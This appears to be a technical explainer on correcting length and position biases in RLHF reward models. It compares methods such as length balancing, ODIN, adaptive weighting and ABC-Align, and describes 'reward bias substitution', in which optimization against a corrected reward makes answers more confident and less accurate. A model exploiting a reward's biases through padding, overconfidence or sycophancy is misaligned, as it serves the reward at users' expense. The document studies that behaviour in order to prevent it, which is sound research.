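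That interpretation is doubtful because the labels used for the check also contain the bias. Suppose the longer answer is truly better by 1 in half of the pairs and worse by 1 in the other half, and annotators add 1 to the longer answer's score. A reward with no length bias would predict 69% of these labels, compared with 73% for answers of equal length that also differ in quality by 1. A perfect correction would therefore also give −4 points. The evidence against R-DPO is clearer at its published strength, where answers shrank from 289 tokens to 138 and the share with formatting rose from 58% to 70%.

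BA-DPO removes only the biases that a developer declares. In the signature experiment, declaring just one of the two attributes left the other bias in place and only partly removed the declared one.

### When length is partly quality

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early paper on length bias, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and for everything else, as does a later method called ODIN. Developers discard the length output before training the language model.

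Length balancing instead removes labels from the data until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as it loses. This also removes evidence that longer answers are better. Suppose two answers are equally good in half of the pairs, the longer one is truly better by 0.8 in the other half, and evaluators always add 0.6 for length. The longer answer wins 72% of the time. To balance the data, the developer must discard 62% of those wins, which lowers every fitted gap in favour of the longer answer by 0.96. When the answers are equally good, the longer one now scores 0.36 lower, so the bias now favours shorter answers.

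Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, compared both approaches with an adaptive one on WebGPT. Their reward is

quality score + w(prompt) × length score,

where the reward model learns from the prompt how much length should count. They then trained language models, which initially wrote 198 tokens on average, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of a model trained on the standard reward:

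| Reward model | Labels predicted | Correlation with length | Tokens per answer after training | Wins and losses against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37%, 28% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that balancing and ODIN fail where length matters. On "length-sensitive" pairs, which they define as those in which the longer answer won, the error rate rose from 19% with the standard reward model to about 45% with either correction. But any reward model that stops favouring length will tend to do worse on these pairs and better on the rest, even if length has no real value. The lower overall accuracy isn't decisive evidence of failure either, because a corrected reward should sometimes disagree with biased labels.

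The comparisons between trained models are better evidence that balancing can hurt. Training with the balanced reward cut answers to well below their original length, and these shorter answers lost to the standard model's much more often than they won. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, but that can't explain why the adaptive model's answers beat the standard model's despite being shorter.

The adaptive method can also learn a bias that depends on the question. If evaluators overvalue length in medical answers, w(prompt) will be too high for medical questions. In further tests with other datasets and larger or newer language models, the adaptive method was always more accurate than the other two corrections but usually slightly less accurate than the standard reward model.

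Other methods model the length bias directly or add data to counteract it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) learns a curve relating length to reward, so it can represent a preference for longer answers that levels off after a few paragraphs. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) adds generated pairs designed to separate content from verbosity. Adding pairs avoids discarding informative labels, but it depends on being able to change content and verbosity independently.

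### Borrowing from a few trusted labels

A small trusted set lets a developer correct a bias without naming it. *ABC-Align* combines three estimates of how to adjust the reward at each training step. T comes from the trusted labels, M from biased labels on the same pairs, and N from biased labels on a much larger set:

adjustment = M + a × (T − M) + b × (N − M).

T − M estimates the error in the biased labels. N − M averages zero if both sets of pairs come from the same population, so b affects only the noise. If B is the average error from using the biased labels, an error of (1 − a)B remains. Setting a = 1 removes it completely but leaves much of the noise from having few trusted labels. With unlimited biased labels, the best compromise is

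a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of trusted labels in each step and S is the part of their noise that the biased labels can't help to cancel. For B² = 0.01, S = 1 and n = 50, the best a is 0.33. The expected squared error is then 0.007, compared with 0.02 at a = 1 and 0.01 from the biased labels alone. With n = 1,000, a rises to 0.91. The method tunes a and b during training, so the developer doesn't need to know B or S.

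In one experiment, 5% of the labels came from the original human preferences and small reward models supplied the rest. One of these models agreed with human preferences 74% of the time. With its labels, the method correctly predicted 78% of held-out preferences, compared with 66% using only the human labels and 68% from simply pooling the two sets of labels.

Some of this gain may not come from correcting bias. Accuracy still rose from 66% to 71% when the other labels came from an untrained model that agreed with people only at chance. Those labels should contain almost no information about preferences, so the improvement may come from a side effect such as smoother training.

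The experiment also treated the dataset's human labels as correct. If those labels share a length bias with the model's labels, T − M will not reveal it, and neither will held-out labels from the same people. A trusted set has to come from a process that avoids the error, such as review by careful evaluators who have time to check facts. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using annotators known to be unbiased to decide how much of a shared preference BA-DPO should remove, but they have not tested this.

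### When the bias moves elsewhere

Correcting one bias can expose another. Suppose a learned reward adds 0.5 for a long answer and 0.5 for a confident one. The starting model writes long, hedged answers half the time and short, confident ones the other half. Both kinds of answer get a bonus of 0.5, so training leaves them equally common. If the developer removes the length bonus, training with λ = 0.5 raises the share of short, confident answers to 73%.

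Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their length-penalty experiment, described earlier, the strongest penalty (8 points of reward per 100 tokens) cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions.

A likely reason the length penalty made answers more confident is that hedging takes words. At the strongest penalty, an answer loses 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. The experiment doesn't show that confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also leave out useful reasoning. But training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible for both changes.

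Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The outcome also depends on the starting model, so the same reward model, with the same test scores, can lead to different results. If the starting model in the example had written only hedged answers, both long and short, removing the length bonus would have ended the bias without making the model more confident.

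A fixed test can also hide an overcorrection. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores of a finished reward model to correct its length bias. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but training compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

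The researchers recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, by best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Even the recommended test covers only the features that a developer measures.

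### One dataset with two biases

Suppose a team has 50,000 comparisons between answers from an older and a newer chatbot. Evaluators favour long answers and answers shown first. The software showed the newer chatbot's answer second in a randomly chosen 80% of pairs.

The order bias is easier to correct, because nobody thinks screen position makes an answer better. The newer chatbot wins 55% of comparisons when its answer comes second and 69% when it comes first. If we treat the pairs as alike, these rates correspond to log-odds of 0.2 and 0.8. Their average, 0.5, is the newer chatbot's advantage without the order bias, and half their difference, 0.3, is the bonus for coming first. Ignoring position would give an advantage of only 0.31. The team therefore includes a position term when it fits the reward model, then drops that term. If the newer chatbot's answer had always come second, the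 team would first have to collect some labels in the opposite order.

The fitted length term is 0.3 per 100 tokens, but some of that may reflect useful content. The team adds 100 uninformative tokens to each answer in a sample and has the same evaluators compare the padded and original versions in random order. The padded version wins 55% of 1,600 comparisons, which implies a bonus of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05. The team decides that padding has no value and fixes the length term at 0.2 per 100 tokens.

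Removing the whole 0.3 could reverse some rankings. Suppose an answer is 300 tokens longer than another and truly better by 0.2, but evaluators act as if it were better by 0.8. Subtracting 0.6 recovers the true gap, while subtracting 0.9 puts the worse answer first. Length balancing could cause the same problem and would also discard labels. A language-model judge could flag labels that seem to reward padding, but the team would still need the padded pairs to check the judge.

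The 0.2 is an average, so the team repeats the calculation separately for explanation requests and simple factual questions. If the bonuses clearly differ, it uses a separate length term for each. It also asks a few careful evaluators to label 500 ordinary pairs and keeps these labels for testing.

The team then briefly trains two different starting models, each with and without the corrections, and compares the answers. If padding falls and accuracy holds, it keeps the length term. If the answers become more confident and less accurate, it tries a smaller length term or adds a confidence term, then repeats the test. When collecting new labels, the team shows each chatbot's answer first half the time so that the order bias no longer favours either chatbot. It still needs the length term for these labels.
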